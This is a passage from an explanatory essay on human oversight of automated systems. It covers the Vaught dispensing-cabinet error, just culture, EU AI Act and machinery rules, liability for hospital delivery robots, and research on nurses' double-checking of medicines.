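The second case comes from a hospital and involves a much simpler machine, an automated dispensing cabinet. This is a locked store that releases a drug when a nurse selects it on a screen. Normally the nurse chooses from the medicines ordered for the patient. An override lets the nurse take others, which is useful in an emergency but removes a check.

In December 2017, a claustrophobic patient at Vanderbilt University Medical Center needed the sedative Versed before a scan. According to Patient Safety Solutions' *Patient Safety Tip of the Week*, the scanning staff asked for a nurse from the neurological intensive care unit because their own nurses couldn't monitor the patient. RaDonda Vaught took the job on her way to another task. When she couldn't find Versed in the patient's profile on the drug cabinet, she used the override, typed "VE" and chose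 the first drug on the list, while talking to a new colleague she was training. The drug was vecuronium, which paralyses the muscles, including those used for breathing.

Vaught gave the injection and left. The patient suffered a cardiac arrest and later died. In March 2022 a jury acquitted Vaught of reckless homicide but convicted her of criminally negligent homicide and gross neglect of an impaired adult. A judge sentenced her to three years' probation.

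Prosecutors could point to several missed checks. According to ECRI's *avoiding the blame game in preventing medical errors*, an article from a patient-safety organisation that opposed the prosecution, Vaught told inspectors that she had not verified the drug's name and had not stayed with the patient. There were visible warnings on the vial and on the cabinet's screen. Versed comes as a liquid, but vecuronium comes as a powder that a nurse has to mix with liquid, so she had to prepare the drug in an unfamiliar way and still didn't stop. Reading the label takes seconds and is among the first things that nurses learn. The patient could not protect herself, and a nurse who uses an override has even more reason to check the label.

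Vaught made a commission error by accepting what the machine gave her even though the label contradicted it. Her error differs from Vasquez's lapse because she was trying to do her job and could gain only a little time by skipping the check.

Vanderbilt had made the error easier. Versed is a brand name for midazolam, so a nurse who searches a list of generic names for "VE" will not find it. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare, inspected the hospital. CMS's *Vanderbilt Corrective Plan* (2018) sets out the deficiencies and the hospital's remedies. Miller (2018), in a blog post for a company that sells accident investigation methods, picks out several details from the inspectors' report. Vaught was working as a "help all" nurse, a role with no job description or formal training. The policy on monitoring patients after they received a drug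 did not specify how or how often to do it. Staff could also easily bypass the cabinet's safeguards, even for high-risk drugs. The television station WBIR reported the inspectors' finding that the hospital had failed to monitor the patient.

Vanderbilt's public statement instead emphasized that a staff member had "bypassed multiple safety mechanisms" (Nashville Medical News, *Vanderbilt Comments on Patient Error, CMS Corrective Action Plan*). That was true, but a mechanism that staff can bypass by typing two letters offers little protection. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices warned in *Safety Enhancements Every Hospital Must Consider* that the same error "could happen anywhere" because so many hospitals had the same weaknesses.

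The hospital did face a penalty. HealthLeaders reported that federal regulators had notified Vanderbilt that it had broken Medicare's conditions on patients' rights and nursing services, and that Medicare would stop paying for patients admitted after 9 December 2018. The threat to its income led Vanderbilt to submit a plan of correction with a list of changes within weeks, and CMS quickly restored its status. Vaught's conviction came more than three years later and could not change how the cabinet worked.

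### Does punishment stop people reporting errors?

Many nurses feared that the Vaught case would lead their colleagues to keep quiet about errors. ECRI argues that prosecuting errors will "drive them underground" and that punishment cannot prevent unintentional mistakes.

The second half of that argument goes too far. People don't overlook a label on purpose, but they can decide to take more care, and the students whom Skitka, Mosier and Burdick made accountable made fewer errors. The first half is a prediction about reporting, and some evidence supports it.

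In a 1996 study of eight hospital units, Amy Edmondson found more detected medication errors in units whose nurses rated their managers and working relationships more highly. She had expected better-run teams to make fewer errors, and concluded that these nurses were more willing to report and discuss mistakes, so more came to light. A study of only eight units can't establish the cause, but it gives managers reason not to take a low number of reports as proof of safety.

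A Danish law passed in 2001 required air traffic controllers to report incidents and made it an offence not to. It also kept the reports confidential and protected the people who made them from punishment. The national air traffic service received 980 reports in the first year, compared with 15 the year before. Fear of punishment had probably kept some controllers from reporting, but nobody can tell how much of the increase came from the protection and how much from the new duty.

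Neither example shows how many accidents the extra reports prevented. Reporting should still help somewhat with robot fleets, because the robots share software. Suppose a porter releases a cart that brushes against a walking frame without hurting anyone, and the log records a normal delivery. If she reports what she saw, engineers may find a flaw that affects every cart in the hospital. But she has good reason to say nothing if she expects a reprimand for releasing the cart, and then the next porter will release one with the same flaw.

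### Just culture

Hospitals and airlines have tried to keep staff reporting incidents without giving up discipline altogether, usually through an approach called "just culture". In the version associated with David Marx, an American engineer and lawyer, the employer's response depends on the kind of conduct, not on how much harm followed.

| Conduct | What a porter might do | Employer's response |
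|---|---|---|
| Slip | Means to release cart 6 but presses the button for cart 9 | Support her and fix the screen |
| Risky habit | Stops looking along the corridor because it is always empty and she is busy | Coach her and remove the reasons for the shortcut |
| Recklessness | Sees a patient in the way and releases the cart anyway to save time | Discipline her |

Employers often add a substitution test, which the psychologist and accident researcher James Reason helped to popularise. They ask whether another worker with the same training would have done the same in that situation. If so, punishing the worker involved will achieve little.

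Just culture would generally punish only recklessness, so it gives a different answer from the criminal law in Vaught's case. The jury acquitted her of recklessness but convicted her of negligence. Under Tennessee law, a reckless person knows of a serious risk and ignores it, while a criminally negligent person should have known of it but didn't. Vasquez's case is easier to reconcile with just culture, because Arizona defines endangerment as recklessly putting another person in danger. Even so, someone defending Vasquez could argue that watching a phone had become a habit among Uber's operators, 18 of whom had already been caught doing it.

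That defence illustrates the main objection to just culture, that it can excuse carelessness. Almost any lapse looks like a habit if enough people share it. On a ward where every nurse skips the label, each of them would pass the substitution test, and a patient's family would learn that nobody had done anything punishable. Coaching is also a mild consequence for a careless nurse. She may reasonably conclude that her first serious lapse will go unpunished, and retraining her does not help the patient she harmed.

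The objection is right that some workers need a firmer response, and just culture allows for one if a person keeps ignoring the coaching. It is less convincing about the ward where everyone skips the label. If the hospital dismisses one nurse there, the others will probably keep skipping it because they face the same pressures. The test correctly identifies a fault that the hospital has to correct, but it works only if the hospital does so. An employer that excuses the staff without changing the roster has adopted only the lenient half of just culture.

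Employers can also abuse the categories in the other direction. The manager who gave a porter four floors to cover has an interest in calling her shortcut reckless. A hospital could ask someone outside the department to classify her conduct before telling them how badly the patient was hurt. Planted faults would also help. If eight of ten porters approve the same planted request to move a blocked cart, the hospital can hardly claim that the one whose cart hit a patient was unusually careless.

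## What the law requires of the organisation that deploys robots

Hospitals can choose whether to adopt just culture, but workplace safety law is compulsory. It already covers robots because it applies to dangers at work in general. American, European and British laws all put the main duty on the employer, and they differ mostly in how they treat a careless worker.

In the United States, the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 requires employers to keep their workplaces free of recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. Employees must follow the safety rules that apply to their own conduct, but the Act contains no fines for those who don't. In *Atlantic & Gulf Stevedores* (1976), dockworkers had refused to wear hard hats, and a federal appeals court held that the regulator could penalise their employers but not the workers.

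EU countries base their safety laws on Framework Directive 89/391. It requires workers to take care, as far as possible, of their own safety and that of anyone their work affects, in line with their training and instructions. Under Article 5(3), these duties do not affect the principle that the employer is responsible. The directive also gives employers a list of priorities, which begins with avoiding risks and ends with giving workers instructions. A hospital that tells its porters to look harder when it could slow its carts down near the wards is using the last measure on the list before an earlier one.

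Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 is the harshest of the three towards individuals. An employee who fails to take reasonable care of herself or others commits a crime punishable by up to two years in prison. The same applies to a director or manager whose consent, connivance or neglect led to the organisation's offence.

| | United States | EU directive | Great Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
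| Main duty | Employer | Employer | Employer |
| Careless worker | Has duties but faces no fine under the Act | Has duties; each country sets the penalties | Courts can fine or imprison her |
| Directors and managers | Rarely liable under the Act | Each country decides | Courts can fine or imprison them |
| Employer's duty to patients and visitors | Not under this Act | Left to national law | Yes, under section 3 |

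American employers may plead "unpreventable employee misconduct" as a defence if they had a rule against the conduct, taught staff the rule, checked for violations and enforced the rule when they found any. Uber banned phones in its test cars but rarely watched the recordings of its operators, so it would have struggled to show that it checked for violations.

The Court of Appeal reasoned similarly in the British case *R v HTM* (2006), in which two road workers died when a mobile lighting tower touched an overhead power cable. British regulations do not allow an employer to use an employee's mistake as a defence in itself. The court nevertheless let the company argue that it had trained the men properly and had done everything reasonably practicable. In both countries, then, the porter's name in a log is of little help to a hospital, and its best defence is evidence of its own training, staffing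 and spot checks.

The fines may be too small to persuade a hospital to add staff. In 2025, the maximum American penalty for one serious violation was $16,550, while a second porter working an eight-hour shift every night at $24 an hour would cost about $70,000 a year. Compensation claims can be far larger than the fines and probably give a hospital more reason to hire the second porter.

### The AI Act's rules on oversight

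The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds more specific duties, but only for AI systems it classes as high-risk. It distinguishes the provider, who develops a system, from the deployer. VDE, a German engineering association, quotes the legal definition of a deployer as a person or body "using an AI system under its authority". A porter uses the cart under the hospital's authority, so the hospital, not the porter, is the deployer.

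Article 14 is mainly about design. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 14*, people must be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use, including through suitable screens and controls. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the provider to enable overseers to understand the system's limits, notice when it behaves abnormally, interpret its output, override it and stop it safely.

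The law also requires that overseers be able to stay aware of automation bias. Awareness does not eliminate the bias, since crews in Skitka's experiment who had learned about commission errors still followed more than two-fifths of the wrong directions.

Article 26 requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions and, in the words of the European Commission's *Article 26*, to assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority", as well as support. According to The Art of Service's *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.26*, deployers must also monitor the system, report risks and incidents to the provider, keep automatic logs for at least six months, and inform workers before using the system at work. After a serious incident, they must also notify the authorities. A breach of Article 26 can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

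Many approvers lack authority and support. A porter has little of either if she covers four floors and needs her manager's permission to hold a cart for ten minutes. However, Article 26 sets no maximum number of robots per person. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems* quotes a further clause that preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources. A hospital could use this clause to defend having few staff on shift, and an inspector would have to argue that the porter had too little support to oversee anything.

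The Act specifies a number of overseers only for remote biometric identification systems, such as face recognition. According to *EU AI Act human oversight*, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, so a countersignature wouldn't count. This is the same idea as the independent double check of a medicine, but the rule does not cover robots.

### When a robot counts as high-risk

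The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026, changed the test for high-risk systems and the consequences of being classed as one. The steps below combine the original Act with the amendments in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

1. Check whether the robot uses AI at all. A cart that stops whenever a laser scanner detects an object, following fixed rules that engineers wrote, generally doesn't use AI for that function.
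2. Check whether the AI is a safety component or is itself the regulated product. A safety component is one that prevents or reduces danger, or one whose failure would endanger people or property. AI that serves only efficiency or convenience doesn't count, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.
3. Check whether an independent body has to assess the product before sale. For machinery, this applies to safety functions with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. An independent assessment required only for other reasons, such as radio interference, no longer counts, so a cart does not become high-risk because of its wireless connection.
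4. If the answer is yes at every step so far, the system is high-risk. Check next which product law covers it. For medical devices, Articles 14 and 26 apply directly. For machinery they don't, because the Omnibus moved machinery to a list of products that are exempt from most of the Act.
5. Check separately whether any of the software does a job listed in Annex III of the Act. One such job is managing workers, which includes allocating tasks according to individual behaviour and evaluating performance.

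The second step depends partly on what the manufacturer claims. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that the provider determines a system's intended purpose. A company might describe its route planner as a tool for faster deliveries. That description is fair if a separate scanner would stop the cart despite a planning error, because the error would then only cause delay. If the planner is what keeps the cart away from a staircase, its failure would endanger people, and it counts as a safety component however the company describes it.

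The phrase "self-evolving behaviour" is less clear. It fits software that keeps learning after delivery, but manufacturers and regulators can reasonably disagree about whether it covers a vision system that engineers trained once and then froze. Many robots are likely to use such systems.

| System | High-risk? | Rules on oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery cart with AI only for choosing quick routes | No | Machinery law and workplace safety law |
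| Delivery cart with a self-evolving AI system that stops it for people | Yes | Machinery law, with AI requirements still to come |
| Surgical robot with an AI safety function that needs independent assessment | Yes | Articles 14 and 26 |
| Fleet software that assigns requests to porters according to their past speed | Yes, through Annex III | Articles 14 and 26 |

Employers may overlook the last row. For example, the high-risk rules may cover the software that scores a hospital's porters but not the hospital's cart. Article 26 would then oblige the hospital to provide a competent overseer only for the software.

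The relevant dates are spread over almost two years:

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 9 December 2026 | The new Product Liability Directive, for products placed on the market after that date |
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation |
| 2 December 2027 | Articles 14 and 26 for Annex III systems, such as software that manages workers |
| 2 August 2028 | Articles 14 and 26 for high-risk AI in medical devices and similar products; AI requirements for machinery |

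Older designs can remain exempt from the Act for much longer. A manufacturer that sells one unit of a surgical robot before August 2028 can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements, as long as it does not significantly change the design. Neither the manufacturer nor a private hospital that buys the robot in 2031 would have duties under these rules. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed.

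### What the Omnibus left out for machinery

Before the Omnibus, a robot with a high-risk safety function would have had to meet both the AI Act and machinery law. *The EU Omnibus Carve-Out*, by the testing company Intertek, describes the risk of duplicate documents and assessments. The European Commission must now write AI requirements into the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, detailed rules that it adopts under powers given by the legislature. Northern Ireland's Department for the Economy (2026) lists risk management, data governance, quality management and incident reporting among the obligations that these rules must reflect.

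*What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* concludes that "the protection is not dropped, it is relocated", which is largely true for manufacturers but not for deployers. The delegated acts must reflect the requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 14, and four other articles on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and incident reports. Article 26, which sets out deployers' duties, isn't on that list. Unless lawmakers add something, the deployer of a high-risk delivery robot will have none of the AI Act's duties to appoint competent overseers, keep logs or report incidents.

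Workplace safety law fills part of this gap. The Framework Directive already requires employers to train workers on new equipment, consider their capabilities before assigning tasks and consult them about new technology. It doesn't require a hospital to keep a robot's logs or tell the manufacturer about a near miss. Manufacturers will have a new duty to report incidents, but they will depend on hospitals to tell them what happened, and hospitals have no duty to do so.

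The Omnibus also affects training. Deployers of AI must take measures to support their staff's "AI literacy", but the short list of provisions that still apply to high-risk machinery omits this duty. Read literally, the law gives a hospital this duty for a cart with harmless route-planning AI but not for one whose AI decides when to stop for people, which lawmakers can hardly have intended.

Consumer and worker advocates object to the whole change. IAPP's *EU agrees to amend AI Act, clarifies overlap with machinery rules* reports that the consumer organisation BEUC fears delegated acts could weaken existing safeguards, while the industry group DIGITALEUROPE welcomed the exemption. Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* attributes the change to lobbying by parts of the machinery industry. The Commission has still to write the rules that will determine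 whether manufacturers' duties become weaker, but the loss of Article 26 is easier to judge because the list of articles is already law.

### What a supervisor must be able to see

The Machinery Regulation does more for the porter in one respect than the AI Act would have. It sets requirements for autonomous mobile machines, which work without constant interaction with an operator, and for their supervisors. A supervisor here is the person who oversees the machine remotely, usually through a screen. In a hospital, this is often the approver, not her line manager.

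These machines must either work in an enclosed area with guards or protective devices, like robots on a fenced warehouse floor, or be able to detect people and obstacles nearby, like a hospital cart. If a machine has a remote supervisory function, that function must limit the supervisor to stopping the machine, starting it, or moving it to a safe position. It must allow these actions only when she can see the area where the machine moves and works, directly or through something like a camera, and the machine's protective devices are working. The machine must also alert her to dangers that need her attention, and it must be unable to run when the supervisory function is off.

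For remote restarts, this rule addresses the worst part of the porter's job, because a button that releases a cart into a corridor she can't see would generally break it. The manufacturer has to make errors easier to detect before the hospital asks anyone to check for them. It must also avoid creating monitoring tasks that require long concentration, as the old machinery directive already required.

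The rule makes the supervisory function compulsory only "where relevant", and manufacturers may argue about when that is. Fitting a camera doesn't ensure that the porter looks at the picture, and a manufacturer can comply without knowing how many carts each porter will have to watch. The regulation applies to machines that come onto the market from January 2027, so hospitals that keep the carts they bought in 2024 will gain nothing from it.

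An employer can make safe equipment less safe by modifying it. For example, the hospital's technicians might disable the camera check because the porters complain that it slows them down. If the manufacturer hadn't planned for that change and it creates a new hazard or a greater risk that calls for extra protection, the law can treat the hospital as the manufacturer of the modified cart. The hospital would then have to assess the cart's safety and take responsibility for its design.

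### What changes for manufacturers when someone is hurt

A person injured by a defective product in the EU can claim compensation from the manufacturer without proving that it was careless. The new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, explicitly extends this rule to software, including AI. A manufacturer that still controls the software after the sale can also be liable for defects that appear later, for instance because it sent out a bad update or failed to provide one needed for safety. If a faulty update to every robot cart in a hospital causes injuries, the manufacturer can therefore be liable even if each cart was sound when it left the factory.

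Victims will also find it easier to prove their case. If a claimant shows that her claim is plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and can presume that the product was defective if the manufacturer refuses. The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety requirement intended to prevent the kind of injury that occurred. A cart that a porter could restart without seeing the corridor might well break such a requirement. The manufacturer can try to rebut the presumption.

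Under Article 13, the manufacturer remains fully liable when a defect and a third party's conduct together cause an injury, so the porter's mistake in approving the action doesn't reduce what the manufacturer owes the victim. The manufacturer may then try to recover part of the money from the hospital under national law. The victim's own fault can reduce the award.

The directive is less useful for claims against deployers, because a hospital that only uses a robot isn't liable under it. The Commission has also withdrawn its proposal for a separate AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to sue users of AI for negligence. Claims against hospitals and warehouses still depend on each country's law.

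The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises manufacturers to base risk assessments on current technical standards until official ones appear, and to take account of the state of science and technology if they want to avoid liability. That arguably includes decades of research on automation bias. A company ignores this research if it designs a release screen without allowing for porters pressing buttons from habit.

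### Does an approver's signature protect the employer?

In common-law countries, an employer is generally liable for harm that employees negligently cause in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. Lawyers call this vicarious liability. Releasing a cart is plainly part of a porter's work, so a hospital can't protect itself by proving that the porter failed to look along the corridor. That proof would establish an injured visitor's case against the hospital.

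The hospital might make each porter sign a statement that she has checked the corridor and accepts responsibility. The injured visitor never agreed to this, so it can't take away her right to sue the hospital. The signature could still be evidence that the porter knew the rule, but not that she checked the corridor.

In *Wilsons & Clyde Coal v English* (1937), the House of Lords held that an employer can delegate the work of providing a safe system but remains liable if the system is unsafe. A miner was walking out at the end of his shift when someone started the haulage machinery, and it crushed him. The company argued in its defence that it had handed safety over to a qualified manager, as mining law required. The case closely resembles the release of a robot into an occupied corridor, because the machinery was started while a man was in its path.

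Vicarious liability doesn't protect the employee completely. In *Lister v Romford Ice* (1957), a lorry driver reversed into his father, a fellow employee. The employer's insurer paid the father and then sued the son in the employer's name, and a narrow majority of the House of Lords held that he had to repay the money. The decision was so unpopular that British insurers agreed not to bring such claims unless there was collusion or wilful misconduct. The law would still allow a hospital to recover the money from a porter, who is protected mainly by custom and by the fact that she could rarely pay.

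Other countries protect the employee more firmly. French courts generally don't hold employees personally liable to victims if they stayed within the limits of their job. German labour courts charge an employee nothing for slight negligence, divide the loss between her and her employer for ordinary negligence, and usually make her pay in full only for gross negligence. However, a German employer can sometimes avoid liability in tort by proving that it chose and supervised the employee carefully, although a patient with a contract may still be able to claim under it.

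Another organisation can be liable if it employs the approver. If a technician at the manufacturer's remote support centre carelessly releases the cart, her employer would normally be liable for her carelessness. The hospital would still be liable for its own failings, such as ignoring earlier complaints about the cart. Contracts for remote support therefore need to specify who may release a robot, and the log needs to include the employer of whoever released it.

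Gaube and colleagues define human oversight as a "control and safety layer" within a larger system of risk management. This suggests that oversight is a control and does not transfer accountability. That is largely true for compensation, because the hospital usually pays whether the error was the porter's or its own. It is less true for punishment. An employer that trained, equipped and supervised its staff properly may avoid a safety conviction when one of them ignores the rules, and in Britain that worker may face prosecution. Even then, the employer avoids conviction because it ran the control well, and merely having an approver would not have been enough.

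### Who answers for an injury after an approved restart

Suppose a hospital buys a new model of delivery cart in the spring of 2027, in an EU country that makes employers liable for their employees' negligence. One night, the cart stops at a doorway and sends a request to resume. A porter covering four floors presses "release" on her tablet, where a frozen camera picture shows an empty corridor. The cart drives into a visitor and breaks her hip.

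In the table, the supervisor is the line manager who set the roster.

| | Answers for | Answers to | Records that would help to decide it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Why the cart didn't detect the visitor; why it accepted a restart without a live picture | The visitor, through product liability; the authority that supervises products | Sensor data, software versions, risk assessment, earlier complaints |
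| Deployer | Staffing, training and maintenance; the porter's negligence, if any | The visitor; the workplace safety inspectorate | Rosters, instructions for use, fault reports, results of planted faults |
| Supervisor | Giving one porter four floors; how he dealt with reports of frozen pictures | The hospital; in some countries, a criminal court | Emails, staffing requests, complaints from porters |
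| Approver | Whether she looked, and whether she could have noticed that the picture was frozen | The hospital; sometimes a court or the visitor | The picture she saw, the time she took, her other requests, her training |

How responsibility is divided depends on what the records show. If a porter had reported frozen pictures two weeks earlier and the manager had ignored her, the hospital would be at fault even if nobody on duty that night was careless. The manufacturer would also struggle to defend itself, since the cart should not have accepted the command. The porter would have a good defence, provided the tablet gave no sign that the picture was old.

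If instead the picture was live and the visitor was clearly visible, the porter was probably negligent. The hospital would still have to compensate the visitor, and might fairly discipline the porter. The manufacturer would also bear some responsibility, because a cart meant to detect people should have stopped, whoever released it.

In another version, the hospital's technicians had disabled the camera check to speed up deliveries. The manufacturer could then argue that the cart was safe when it left the company's control, and the hospital might take on the manufacturer's liability for the part it changed. The porter might not have known that the check existed.

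The visitor usually doesn't have to wait for these parties to settle how much each owes. Suppose she is owed €90,000, and a court finds the manufacturer two-thirds responsible and the hospital one-third. In most European countries she can collect the whole sum from either of them, and the one that pays can then claim the other's share. If the manufacturer is bankrupt, the hospital may have to bear the full €90,000, which gives it a reason to check a supplier's insurance before buying.

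A visitor in the United States could bring similar claims under state law. If the cart had hit a nurse instead, she would normally receive workers' compensation without proving fault. She generally couldn't sue the hospital for negligence, but she could still sue the manufacturer.

A victim normally has three years to bring a product liability claim, and the evidence could disappear before they sue. The Machinery Regulation provides for data on the decisions of software-based safety systems to be stored for one year, and records of safety software versions for five years, but only so that authorities can check that the machine complies. Article 26's six-month minimum for logs would not apply to this cart. The hospital should therefore copy the data on the day of the accident, including the picture that was on the porter's tablet.

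### Do oversight rules make weak checking look respectable?

Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, argued against rules of this kind in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies and concluded that people can't reliably do what most of them require. He thinks the policies therefore do harm, because agencies can justify using faulty algorithms by saying that somebody is checking them. He proposes that before an agency uses an algorithm, it should have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that the proposed oversight works.

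Writing about software agents, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that governance frameworks list what overseers must be able to do but rarely address whether people can realistically do it at each decision, which leaves nearly the whole burden on the user. They want deployers to train staff to recognise fatigue, rotate them to protect their attention, and preserve the skills they need to spot errors. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight gives people responsibility without the power to prevent harm, creating only an illusion of control.

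Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires a deployer to measure how many errors its overseers catch. A hospital could appoint a trained porter, give her a stop button, keep its logs for six months and have every document in order, while she approved each request unread. The documents might even count against her. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* observes that how closely the overseer followed the instructions will matter if the system causes harm. A manufacturer can easily write an instruction to "verify that the path is clear before every release", but a porter covering four floors would break it every night.

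European lawmakers and regulators have two replies. The first rests on the structure of the AI Act. Article 9 requires providers to remove or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, and Article 15 separately requires accuracy and robustness. Providers cannot use an attentive overseer to excuse a robot that fails to detect people. The Machinery Regulation likewise requires the robot to protect people whether or not anyone is supervising it.

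In guidelines first adopted in 2017, Europe's data protection authorities explained that a company can't escape the rules on automated decisions by adding a token human check. The check must be meaningful, and the person who makes it must have the authority and competence to change the decision. The guidelines concern decisions based on personal data, such as refusing a loan, but Article 26 is worded similarly enough that an inspector could apply the same reasoning to the overseer of a surgical robot.

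These replies defend the rules as written better than they defend the way organisations are likely to apply them. An inspector can verify a training certificate in a minute, but has to watch a ward for hours to learn whether anyone reads the labels. Green's demand for evidence would close much of the gap between the rules and their application, and planting faults is a practical way for a deployer to meet it. A regulator could ask the hospital for its detection rate and false-stop rate at each level of staffing, and the hospital could start measuring them without a new statute.

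## Hospitals: medicines, delivery robots and surgery

Hospitals use the word "approve" for very different acts. A pharmacist approves a bag of medicine that a robot has mixed, a nurse approves a cart's delivery, and a surgeon approves the plan a robot will follow to cut bone. Each has different evidence to judge by, and a mistake in surgery is much harder to reverse than a mistake in a delivery.

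### Who signs between the prescription and the bedside

Suppose a doctor prescribes an antibiotic that a nurse will give through a drip. National rules and local policies differ, but in a hospital where a robot mixes the medicines, the approvals typically run as follows.

| Step | Who approves | What they can check | What they can't see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescription | Pharmacist | Dose, allergies, clashes with other drugs | Whether the diagnosis is right |
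| Loading the robot | Technician | That each vial's barcode matches its slot | Whether a vial contains what its label states |
| Release of the mixed bag | Pharmacist | The robot's record of vials and volumes; the new label | The dose in a clear liquid |
| Delivery | Technician who loads the cart; nurse who empties it | Ward and patient names on the labels | The dose in the bag |
| Bedside | Nurse, sometimes two | Wristband, label, drip rate | The dose in the bag |

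If a robot fills a correctly labelled medicine bag with the wrong contents, nobody after the pharmacist can spot the error. A colourless drug looks the same at ten times the correct dose, so the nurse will match the label to the wristband and find nothing wrong. Penalising staff cannot make the error visible at that stage. The pharmacist can catch it if she opens the robot's records, and her manager decides whether she has time to.

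If a technician loads a medicine-mixing robot with the wrong vials and no scanner detects the error, the robot can repeat it in every bag until somebody notices. Picking up the wrong vial while mixing by hand usually spoils only one dose.

The nurse is in the best position to notice when a properly prepared bag of medicine is about to go to the wrong patient. *Assistive robotic systems in nursing care* describes a robot called WDBOT that collects the medicines a ward has ordered and goes round the patients with a nurse, who checks each medicine and confirms it on a tablet computer. This is a sensible point at which to ask for approval, because the nurse has both the medicine and the patient in front of her.

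Many hospitals also ask a second nurse to confirm riskier medicines. *A national survey of inpatient medication systems in English NHS hospitals* (2014) found that 85% of responding hospitals required a second check for intravenous drugs, and 97% for injected chemotherapy. These checks provide the best available evidence on what happens when two people share an approval in everyday work.

### What a second signature adds

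In an independent double check, the second nurse reads the prescription and works out the dose without knowing the first nurse's answer, then compares the two. If the first nurse holds up a syringe and says "five milligrams for bed 4, all right?", the question primes her colleague, who is then likely to see five milligrams.

In *Outdated, overused and ineffective*, Westbrook (2026) describes her team's study at a children's hospital in Sydney, where observers watched 298 nurses give more than 5,100 doses on nine wards. Hospital policy required an independent double check for nearly 70% of those doses. Nurses almost always involved a colleague when the policy required it, but only 1% of those checks were independent. In 93% of cases, one nurse primed the other.

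The double checks made no detectable difference. When the policy required a double check, the observers recorded 72 errors per 100 doses with one and 71 without. The rates are high because the researchers counted nearly every departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy. Nurses skipped or left unfinished only 231 of the required checks, so the group without a double check was small, which weakens the comparison. After adjustment for differences between patients, nurses and conditions, the result was compatible with anything from 35% lower to 21% higher odds of an error.

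Nurses also asked for a second check on about a quarter of the doses that didn't require one. Among the doses that didn't require a check, observers recorded 29 errors per 100 doses with one and 37 without, a statistically significant difference. Less experienced nurses were more likely to ask, which suggests that they sought help when they were unsure. But nurses also asked more often when they weren't doing several tasks at once, and they may make fewer errors then anyway.

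The nurses made too few independent checks to show whether such checks work. Westbrook's team therefore ran a randomised simulation in which 82 nurses gave medicines, both in pairs and alone, while the researchers planted errors.

| Nurses | Errors found by one nurse | Errors found with an independent double check | What two unrelated checks would find |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 66.3% | 77.7% | 89% |
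| Under five years' experience | 73.0% | 67.0% | 93% |
| Five years or more | 63.2% | 82.5% | 86% |

The last column is calculated by assuming that one nurse's misses are unrelated to the other's. If each nurse misses 33.7% of errors, both will miss about 11%. The experienced pairs came close to their calculated rate. The newer nurses found no more errors in pairs than alone, and the small drop in the table could be chance.

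Westbrook attributes much of the shortfall to social loafing, people's tendency to put in less effort when they share a task. The newer nurses did find fewer errors as the first checker in a pair than when they worked alone. Some of the shortfall probably occurs because an error that is hard for one nurse to spot is often hard for the other too.

Westbrook wants hospitals to stop requiring double checks. Her article gives the results by experience but omits the overall gain from 66.3% to 77.7%. If a hospital could get independent checks from experienced nurses, it would have some reason to keep them for dangerous drugs. Her better argument is that hospitals can't get such checks. Nurses in the simulation told the researchers that independent checks weren't feasible on a busy ward, and the checks added about five minutes to each set of medicines.

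Other research gives double checks little more support. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama et al., 2020) reviewed 13 studies. Of the three good-quality studies, one linked double checks to fewer errors, one found no link, and one measured only how often nurses complied. None measured harm to patients. Westbrook also cites an American children's intensive care unit that dropped its compulsory double checks for high-risk medicines. Errors, deaths and lengths of stay did not increase over 40 months and 4,417 children, although a modest rise in a rare kind of error might not show up in those figures.

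Nurses mostly believe in double-checking medicines, but they don't always do it fully. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 studies and found mainly practical reasons, including interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded medicine rooms and the lack of a free colleague. It also cites earlier findings that two checkers may each rely on the other, and that junior nurses may hesitate to question a senior's work. Reminders, feedback and barcode systems improved compliance in some studies, but two signatures in a barcode system don't show whether the second nurse checked independently.

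Fylan, Lawton and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Administration of Medicines Intervention (SAM-I)*, cite the Sydney estimate that second checks took about 133 nursing hours a day in one 340-bed hospital, enough for 16 eight-hour shifts. They plan to remove routine double checks from six services in three English hospital trusts. The electronic record will no longer require a second signature, and a nurse who is unsure about one step, such as a calculation, can ask a colleague to check only that step. Leaders must also commit to not blaming staff if something goes wrong. The study will test whether the change is practical, but a later trial would be needed to test its safety.

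A hospital that adds a second approver for its robots' requests can expect the same problem, probably in a worse form, because the screen shows both approvers the answer before they check it. If a cart displays "Ward 5, 12 bags" and asks two nurses to confirm, neither has to count the bags. To make the second approval independent, the hospital would have to hide the cart's count from the second nurse until she had entered her own. That may be worth the effort for chemotherapy, but hardly for clean linen.

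### Doors, lifts and drugs in transit

Approvals for delivery robots are different because most of the robots' requests have nothing to do with medicine. A cart needs a door to open, a lift to arrive or a bed to be moved out of its way. *Scalable and heterogenous mobile robot fleet-based task automation in crowded hospital environments* lists the demands on such robots. They must find their way along corridors, predict where people will walk, share tasks within the fleet, and deal with staff, patients and visitors who may never have encountered one.

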